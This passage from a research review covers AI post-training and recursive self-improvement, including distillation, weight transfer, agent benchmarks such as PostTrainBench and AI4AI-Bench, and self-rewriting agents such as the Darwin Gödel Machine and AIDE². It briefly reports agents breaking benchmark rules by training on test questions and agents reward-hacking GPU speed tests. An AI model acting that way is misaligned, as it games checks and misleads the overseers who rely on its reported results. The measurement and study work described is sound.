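3. Each token y_t gets the score ln(π_teacher(y_t) / π_student(y_t)).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 90%, the token's score is +0.59. If the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −2.30. This method scores every token of every attempt. Ordinary RL gives each attempt a single score, and the student learns nothing when every attempt fails.

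The developers of *Motif 3* (2026) used this version with seven specialist teachers and ignored whether the student's attempts succeeded. DeepSeek found that scoring only the chosen tokens gave noisy results and often made training unstable. For V4 it compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and minimised

L = Σ w_i D_KL(π_student ‖ π_i)

where π_i is teacher i, w_i is its weight, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text the student wrote.

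On-policy distillation from several teachers may not always be worth the added complexity. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned imitation of text matched it, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gain. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports combining specialists without further training by calculating the best weights for each layer directly. This method works only if the specialists share a base model, so it can't carry their skills to a new base of a different size or design.

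Distillation can also damage skills the student already has. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Nvidia guarded against this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier copy of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

### The models distilled from R1

When DeepSeek released R1, it tested how well skills transfer between base models through text. It fine-tuned six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning, without any RL. It also ran RL directly on one of these base models, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps.

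| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B with RL | Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation beat RL on every benchmark and probably took far less compute. The RL run required the model to generate more than 5 million answers, while distillation only required training on 4.3 billion tokens two or three times. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, and the distilled model still performed worse than R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an efficient way to spread ability, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more RL.

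The same data produced very different results on different base models. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled Qwen models scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 70.0%, slightly less than the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, though it did better in science.

### From DeepSeek-V2.5 to R1

DeepSeek had already passed data from one generation of models to the next before it released R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" that supplied reasoning data for V3, and Epoch AI says this early R1 was based on DeepSeek-V2.5, the previous generation. The chain went like this:

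1. The early R1 wrote solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. They were accurate but long and badly formatted.
2. DeepSeek trained an expert model for each field with fine-tuning and RL, to combine R1's habit of checking its work with a shorter, clearer style.
3. The experts wrote many answers, and DeepSeek kept the good ones to fine-tune V3. V2.5 wrote the answers for other subjects, such as creative writing, and people checked them.
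4. DeepSeek trained the final R1 from V3's base model. It reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for subjects other than reasoning, and had V3 rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning to make it readable.

V2.5 also contributed to the last step by writing programs that generated test cases for 7,655 competition programming problems. DeepSeek checked the test cases against solutions known to be right or wrong.

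DeepSeek used the early R1's data in V3's post-training, so the early R1 didn't improve V3-Base, the base model that the final R1 started from. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include synthetic data in V3-Base's pretraining. This sequence therefore shows post-training helping later post-training, not producing a better base model.

To measure what the data was worth, DeepSeek also used it to fine-tune V2.5:

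| Benchmark | V2.5 | V2.5 with the distilled data | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6% | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1% | 37.4% | 40.5% |

On both benchmarks, the data alone closed more than half of the gap between V2.5 and V3. This estimate is rough, because V3 had other new training data and the same examples may have helped its stronger base by a different amount. The data also doubled the average length of V2.5's answers on MATH-500, which made the model more expensive to use.

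### One recipe on several base models

The Allen Institute for AI has applied an open recipe to a series of base models. The institute released the recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), with its data, code and training tools, and first used it on Meta's Llama 3.1. Lambert, who worked on these projects, traces the recipe from Llama 3.1 through OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid in March 2026.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is the hardest test of the recipe, because the new base model replaces some of the Transformer's layers with another kind. Its developers reused Olmo 3's instruction-following data unchanged and regenerated some of the reasoning examples. They had some trouble adapting the recipe to the new network, but they could not have added Olmo 3's weight changes to it.

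Post-training recipes also go out of date. Lambert says they changed more in the past year than in the previous three, as companies moved to training many specialist models and merging them. Nvidia reused the fine-tuning stages from Nemotron 3 Super in its next model, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a substantial redesign of the rest of post-training around on-policy distillation.

### Adding old weight changes to a new base

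Weight changes do sometimes carry over. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and added the difference to a newer base:

new model = new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

This takes one addition per weight and no training. They tried it on two versions of Llama with 8 billion weights:

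| Benchmark | Llama 3.0, post-trained by Meta | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base plus 3.0's changes | Llama 3.1, post-trained by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 81.1% | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.8% | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 31.5% | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.6% | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |

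The transferred changes turned a raw base model into a useful assistant, keeping the old gains but adding little to them. Except at following instructions, the result was about as good as the old assistant, and it was far behind Meta's newer one on MATH. The two base models had almost the same scores, so this was an easy case for transfer.

Transfer in the other direction worked better. Adding Llama 3.1's post-training changes to the older base model raised its MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%, which suggests that most of Meta's improvement on that benchmark came from post-training.

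To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, three from the main part of pretraining and two from midtraining. They fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples from Tülu 3, then applied each snapshot's weight changes to the others. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. With the changes from the other midtraining snapshot it scored 77.1%, but with those from the two earliest snapshots it scored only 19.6% and 17.3%.

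Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. All five snapshots came from one pretraining run. A base model trained from scratch would probably be further from its predecessor than any of those snapshots are from one another, so the method is more likely to help after extra midtraining than after a full replacement of the base model.

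Even a bad transfer can be a good starting point for fine-tuning. The version that scored 19.6% reached 78.6% after fine-tuning, 3 points more than the same snapshot fine-tuned without the transferred changes. Some of that gain may come from training on the same examples twice, since the transferred changes already reflected one round of training on them. When Lin and colleagues carried the changes forward through all five snapshots, fine-tuning again each time, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 6.6 points at the third snapshot and 1.9 at the last.

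### Does a better base make old data obsolete?

A better base model can score higher after fine-tuning on the same data and still gain less from it. Fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 examples raised the GSM8K score of OLMo 2's third snapshot by 36 points, from 24.4% to 60.4%. It raised the fifth snapshot's score by only 10 points, because midtraining had already taught that model much of the same mathematics. Lin and colleagues found that adding the weight changes from an older Llama model's Turkish fine-tuning raised a newer model's score on a Turkish test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The Sinhala changes didn't help, because the newer model was already better at Sinhala than the old fine-tuned one.

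In RL, a model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a better base model makes some tasks useful and others too easy to learn from. A developer with many tasks that were too hard for the old model could therefore gain a lot from a new base without writing any new tasks.

Developers still have to re-sort their training tasks and data when the base model changes. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia replaced some of the RL data it had used for Nemotron 3 Ultra with newer material and checked how the model scored on the tasks before training on them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also describes a set of financial research questions that Nvidia had teacher models solve again. Nvidia then used the measured difficulty to decide which questions to use for fine-tuning and which for RL.

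The answers in training data seem to go out of date faster than the questions. When DeepSeek made R1, it reused some of V3's examples for writing and factual questions, but it generated about 600,000 new examples of reasoning with its latest model. V4 writes its tool calls in a new format, so DeepSeek would have to convert old recordings of tool use before training on them. The tasks and their tests would still work as before. Hard tasks with reliable graders are probably the safest thing to build for a developer who expects to replace the base model, since each new model can produce its own answers.

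### Alternating cheap rounds with pretraining

A feedback loop could run on quick improvements to one base model for several months, then continue on a new base. The developer wouldn't need to repeat the research behind those improvements. It would rerun only the methods that had worked, which takes much less compute than the experiments used to find them.

But the final post-training run has grown. R1's post-training, including R1-Zero, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's whole training, so repeating it would have taken relatively little compute. Leading companies now use several times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, so rerunning it could take more compute than making the new base model. It would also take 9 to 30 days at Olmo 3's pace. The old system could continue doing research during that time, though with fewer chips.

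Replacing the base model helps only if enough of the earlier gains carry over. Suppose ten quick rounds of improvement each make the AI researchers 5% more productive, raising productivity to 1.63 times its original level. A new base model then adds 20%. If all ten gains carry over, productivity rises to 1.95 times the original level. If only five do, it falls to 1.53 times, and the new system is worse than the old one. Some loss is likely, because a better base model already has some of the skills added in those rounds, and changes to the scaffold may no longer suit the new model.

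A developer could lose less progress when replacing the base model by saving each improvement as tasks, graders and checked examples, not only as new weights. It could also train the new model on the old model's best answers before RL, much as DeepSeek did with R1. It could drop tasks the new base model can already do, so that training time doesn't grow as saved material accumulates.

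## Can AI agents carry out post-training themselves?

Each new base model has to go through post-training again, so a feedback loop would run faster if AI agents could do that work. By late 2026, agents given a small base model and a single test to train it for could bring its performance on that test most of the way to that of the developer's own post-trained version, and sometimes higher. They were much worse at inventing training methods, and at OpenAI, people still decided which ideas to pursue.

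### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent got no starter code, training data or settings, so it had to find data, write a training program, run it and submit the trained model. Pairing four base models, of 1.7 billion to 4 billion weights, with seven benchmarks made 28 tasks. The chip time for all 28 cost at most about $840.

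In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It found a public set of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and began training on 203,000 examples. Training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. When the evaluation crashed because of a missing configuration file, it downloaded the file. After a last round of training on 30,000 examples, the model solved 37.3% of the problems, up from none. The agent's API calls cost $4.62.

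The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives averages over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown a few examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Maker's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
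| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (maker's score − base model's score)

With these weights, the overall score measures how much of the gap to the maker's version an agent closed on the average benchmark. Opus 4.6 closed (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap.

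Much of this gain was easy to get. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, so they can score 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give 25%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the average to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's lead over that average comes entirely from function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training raised scores slightly less than the examples did.

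Function calling, in which a model must write a tool request with exactly the right arguments, also produced the clearest wins over human teams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the version from its maker, Hugging Face. An agent also beat Google's version of Gemma on GPQA, by 33% to 31%. These comparisons favour the agents, because each agent trained its model for one test, while the companies trained general assistants. But the agents had only ten chip-hours, while the companies' post-training typically takes thousands.

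Results varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling, despite scoring 89% with Gemma. Some agents also broke the rules, for example by training on test questions. When Rank and colleagues caught a run breaking the rules, they gave it the untrained model's score.

The agents were free to use any method, and nearly all of them chose supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried RL, always after a round of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. Agents focused on revising the data and settings, sometimes through ten versions of one training script. That was a sensible use of ten hours, but Rank and colleagues expect that matching the makers' own post-trained versions will require distillation from stronger models, RL or new methods.

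Scaffolds mattered more here than in the software-repair comparisons with mature scaffolds. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, which was barely more than the untrained models scored. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code. A good scaffold didn't make up for a weak agent. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Claude Code, and many of its runs ended early without a usable model.

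### Scores since March 2026

Agents were already improving quickly before the benchmark came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about five months later.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports higher scores for the best newer agents on the same seven benchmarks, weighted in the same way. These are its scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

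| Benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Alibaba's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| GPQA | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| HealthBench | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| ArenaHard | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

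The untrained model averaged 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap to Alibaba's version. GPT-5.5 closed 57%. Opus 4.6's 36% in March was an average over four base models, so part of the difference may come from the choice of base model. GPT-5.6 Sol's gains went well beyond formatting. The model it trained came within about 7 points of Alibaba's version in grade-school mathematics and within 3 in science.

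Newer agents were still erratic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Alibaba's version at health advice, by 34.9% to 29.6%, but scored zero on function calling, the task where agents had done best in March.

Researchers have tried to make agents more dependable with scaffolds built for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that improved PostTrainBench results. AutoTrainess, by Yu and colleagues, gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping logs, and limits what the agent can do at each stage. DataMaster keeps a tree of the data-preparation methods it has tried and a shared store of useful datasets. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks and records agents working on them, so that developers can train the skill into a model instead of supplying it through the scaffold.

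### Changing the training method

On PostTrainBench, agents mostly applied known methods to new data. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could improve the methods themselves. They took ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and gave an agent four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to rewrite the code. The agent could check its ideas with a quick, approximate test. The researchers then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a test the agent couldn't run.

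To compare the projects, they put all results on one scale. A useless model scores 0, the project's original algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1. An agent that beat the original scored

0.1 + 0.9 × (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

In one project, the original algorithm trained a model to follow instructions correctly 42.4% of the time, and the best agent raised that to 62.2%. The agent gained 19.8 of the 57.6 percentage points needed to reach 100%, so its score was 0.1 + 0.9 × 19.8/57.6, or 0.41.

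Across 29 combinations of model and effort setting, the mean score was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than 40% of the attempts did worse than the original code or produced nothing usable. The scale makes agents look worse than they were, because a perfect result is often out of reach. For example, no algorithm is likely to teach a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve every competition programming problem.

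Half of the projects concerned the post-training of language models:

| Training method | What the score measures | Original | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | competition programming | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| On-policy distillation | competition mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Training a model to predict people's preferences | agreement with preferred answers | 74.9% | 77.1% |
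| Preference tuning | following instructions | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| RL over several turns | solving puzzles | 17.0% | 100% |

Each figure in the last column is the best of 29, so luck alone could explain gains of one or two points. Agents achieved the perfect score on puzzles by dropping RL. They generated puzzles in bulk, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was a good idea, but it works only where a program can find the best move. Without the puzzle project, the mean over all attempts falls to about 0.147.

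Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only how training was run, such as its length, its learning rate or which checkpoint to keep, and their mean score was 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example through a new loss function or new training signals, and their mean score was 0.226. Stronger agents were more likely to attempt this second kind of change, so the difference in scores doesn't show that a weak agent would gain by attempting it. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest increased the share of submissions with such changes from 8% to 64% and doubled the mean score to 0.196.

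An agent can beat an old algorithm by applying a better one it has read about. InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, instead tests whether agents can find a technique that is new to them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which agents had to find something that helped as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced the method. Their best efforts achieved 15% of its gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of chip time. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, but will claim that it can.

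A single technique is limited evidence, and a human team with the same budget might also fail to match a method that was published because it worked unusually well. But the result is consistent with AI4AI-Bench's finding that agents are much better at carrying out research than at coming up with ideas.

### Training a model to choose experiments

Training might improve research judgement too. The obstacle is the cost of feedback, because finding out whether an idea works means training a model with it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculate that RL on 25,600 proposals, at 45 chip-hours each, would cost more than $16 million. Their method, LM2LM, replaces most of the experiments with predictions:

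1. Qwen3.8-27B reads how a small model is trained and what earlier experiments found, then writes eight proposals for improving it.
2. GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each proposal would help, using the results of 100 real experiments as a guide.
3. RL makes proposals with high predicted gains more likely.
4. At three points during training, GPT-6 Astra writes code for the proposals with the highest predictions. The researchers run that code and give GPT-6 Sol the real results.

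This took 200 real experiments and about $56,000, including the RL. The researchers then tested proposals for held-out training setups. Before training, 70% of Qwen's proposals for ordinary language models made the model worse, and the average effect of its proposals was also negative. After training, 39% made the model worse, and the average proposal lowered the loss by 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. Qwen also beat GPT-6 Sol on a family of models that the researchers had left out of Qwen's training entirely.

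The fourth step was essential. When Lin and colleagues left it out, GPT-6 Sol's ability to say which of two proposals was better fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance. Qwen had learned to write the kinds of proposal that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For one family of models, GPT-6 Sol expected a change to help, but it did harm. Without real results to correct that prediction, the share of proposals for that family that included the change rose from 30% to 79%. So an AI system can learn better judgement from a few hundred experiments, but not from predictions alone.

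All the proposals concerned small models trained from scratch, so none would help a loop that kept its base model. Lin and colleagues suggest post-training as a next step. The method should work there too, since a post-training experiment also ends in a measured score, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### One OpenAI model post-trains another

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by itself. OpenAI made the claim in a video presentation but not in the launch announcement or the system card. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt telling it to find the right training configurations, choose chips, start the training script and check that everything was running properly.

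Sol's role was smaller than that suggests. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, explained afterwards that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol adapted it to a smaller model and ran it. Liu still called this a huge deal, since it would have "taken two staff researchers maybe an extra two weeks". If he is right, Sol saved about four person-weeks of expert labour on a real product, a far larger job than anything in PostTrainBench. But people had designed the recipe. The example fits the pattern of recipes being reused across base models, with an agent now doing the adaptation.

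OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), also introduced an internal score for work of this kind, the RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement). The index combines scores on tasks such as debugging research systems, speeding up code for chips, running experiments and improving another model. Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. On one component, PostTrainBench Lite, Sol scored 50.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.8%. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher than Sol on that component, at 51.5%, so a company might do some of this work without its most expensive model.

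Outsiders can't check what the index measures, because the tests are internal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that, despite the improvement, none of the three models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Where people still step in

Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of human labour. Agents wrote research code, fixed technical problems and, increasingly, monitored training runs. One team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers after attendance fell.

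Agent time is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend all day on a bad idea. OpenAI's data on human intervention are more informative. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

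The benchmarks suggest the same division of labour between agents and people. Agents are good at the parts of post-training that have a known method and a quick test: finding and cleaning data, writing and repairing training code, adjusting settings, and adapting an existing recipe to another model. People are still needed to choose what to try when no recipe exists, to check that a higher score reflects a better model, and to balance the model's many abilities. PostTrainBench doesn't test that balancing, because each agent trains a model for a single benchmark and isn't penalised if the model gets worse at everything else.

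How much this limits a feedback loop depends on how much time and compute a failed attempt uses. In AI4AI-Bench, two fifths of attempts leave a model worse off. A company can discard that many failures if each attempt took half a day on one chip, but not if each was a frontier post-training run that took weeks on thousands of chips. Agents can therefore take over small experiments well before a company would trust them to decide what goes into the final run.

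## Do the gains compound when a system improves itself repeatedly?

An AI agent that can post-train another model can also work on itself. Since 2025, researchers have built several agents that repeatedly rewrite their own scaffolds. One raised its score on a set of software repair tasks from 17% to 53%, but a rising score doesn't show that the gains compound.

### Adding up, multiplying and improving faster

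People use the word "compounding" for three different results. First, gains can add up over rounds. If every round adds 2 points to a score, ten rounds add 20. Second, separate enhancements can multiply. A scaffold that halves the cost of each task and a quantized model that costs a third as much to run would together let a developer do six times as much work for the same money. Third, an improved system can be better at making the next improvement, so that it finds larger improvements than its predecessor would have, or finds them sooner. A feedback loop speeds up by itself only if this third result occurs.

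If the system that became six times cheaper also does the research, it can test more ideas with the same budget, which makes it better at finding improvements.

The shape of a score curve can't show whether gains compound. Suppose one in twenty of an agent's proposed changes adds 2 points, and the developer drops the rest. After 100 proposals the score has risen by about 10 points, although the last proposal was no more likely to help than the first. A flattening curve is also ambiguous, because the agent may be getting better at finding improvements while the remaining ones get harder to find.

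A direct test compares improvers:

1. Take an old and a new version of the system, both running on the same model.
2. Give each the same starting agent to improve, with the same budget.
3. Repeat the runs several times, because luck affects which changes each version finds.
4. Measure how much each version improved the starting agent on tasks that neither has seen.

If the old and new versions of a system each try to improve the same starting agent, and the old one raises its score from 30% to 40% while the new one raises it to 45%, the new version is better at making improvements. If both reach 40%, the gains have added up but not compounded, however well the new version does on other tests. For acceleration to last, later versions have to keep getting better at making improvements, and fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them. Economists' growth equations describe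 this balance.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent known as SICA. In each round, the best version so far looks through the earlier versions and their results, chooses one improvement and makes it to its own code. To pick the best version, SICA calculates

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

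with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds per problem. A version can therefore win by being cheaper or faster as well as by solving more tasks.

The underlying models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 and raised the success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified from 17% to 53%. The score reached 47% in round 9, fell to 27% in round 13 and peaked at 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. On competition programming, the score rose only from 65% to 71%.

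Some of the improvement came from filling obvious gaps. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and SICA soon wrote itself an editor that could change just part of one. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that better coding would also help the agent improve itself in later rounds. They didn't run a comparison in which the original agent made every change, so their results can't show whether it did.

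Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran that comparison. Their system takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead. It keeps every version that can still edit code, including mediocre ones, in an archive. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

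1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the parent's score and n is the number of its working children. This favours versions that score well and those that the system hasn't yet explored much. OpenAI's o1 then studies one of the parent's failures and suggests a change, and the parent makes the change to its own code.

One run took 80 iterations and about two weeks, with the underlying Claude 3.5 Sonnet frozen. The table shows the best scores on subsets of SWE-bench Verified and the multi-language programming benchmark Polyglot.

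| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive: each new version builds on the latest one | 23% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points didn't require a better improver, since the starting agent could find them on its own. The other 11 are evidence of compounding. The full system also produced working agents in 51% of attempts, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change. Without the archive, the figure was also 33%, even though the improver changed. Updating the improver therefore seems to have helped only when the system could return to earlier versions.

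Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 10 points if the version with a fixed improver varies as little. However, the later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, so some of their advantage came from using more inference-time compute.

### The best agent may not have the best descendants

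When the Darwin Gödel Machine always built on its highest-scoring version, it reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, about the same as when the improver never changed. To investigate why the highest scorer can be a poor choice, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants later achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

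Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by the pooled results of its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

family rating = tests passed by the family / tests taken by the family

Suppose agent A passes 10 of its 20 tests and its descendants pass 24 of 80. Agent B passes 8 of 20, but its descendants pass 48 of 80. A has the higher score, but the family rating, which pools an agent's tests with its descendants' tests, is 34% for A and 56% for B, so the system is more likely to build on B. In the experiments, a version of this rating that left out the branch containing the best descendant had a correlation of 0.78 with that descendant's score.

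Wang and colleagues then gave all three systems the same starting agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and a limit of 800 test attempts. SICA reached 50.0%, though repeated errors stopped it before it had used half its attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it used less than half as much processor time.

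Coding skill may still help with self-improvement despite the weak correlations. An agent created late in a run has had little time to produce descendants, and the best score among a few descendants tends to be lower than the best among many. Descendants also inherit their ancestor's code, so they may score well because the ancestor was a good starting point rather than because it was good at making improvements.

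### Letting the agent edit its method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine turns its failures into suggestions using a procedure that people designed for programming and that it can't change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), first released in March 2026, removes this restriction. It combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes the changes, in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite any part of that program, including itself. In runs on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the meta agents added logs of past scores and notes on which changes had gone wrong.

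Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k to measure how well a meta agent improves other agents. The meta agent stays fixed and produces up to k new task agents from a starting agent. Improvement@k is the test score of the new agent that does best on separate validation tasks, minus the starting agent's test score.

They tested this on a task new to the system, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. With 50 attempts, the original meta agent typically achieved no improvement. Meta agents from the earlier runs raised accuracy by 63 percentage points when they started from their own task agents, and by 62 points when they started from the original task agent. These are medians of five runs each.

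This is close to the ideal test, but the starting point exaggerates the result. The original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format could immediately reveal whatever grading ability the model already had. The advantage also nearly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves, runs that began with the experienced meta agents reached 64% and those that began with the original reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

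When the system started from a good grader that people had built, it had much less to gain, and raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. In programming, letting the system edit its own method of improvement brought no visible benefit. The new system scored 34% on the Polyglot tasks, compared with 38% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

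### AIDE²: a research agent rewritten in eight days

On 14 July 2026, the company Weco AI published what it called the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Weco's detailed report, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed in September. It describes a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program to raise a score, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model, until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system runs each rewritten agent on a set of research tasks and grades its solutions on data the agent never saw. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade.

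The fixed sum covers both the agent's tokens and the cost of running its programs, so a new version can't win by spending more on each task, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them raised the grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The first two successes came within six proposals, and the other five took 79 more. Two further runs produced two and four successful rewrites.

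The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks. One of them, improving a weather-forecasting program, was unlike any task the system had used to choose among rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often an agent's code for graphics chips ran fast in an isolated speed test but didn't deliver the gain in real training. This form of reward hacking fell from 55% of cases to 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent.

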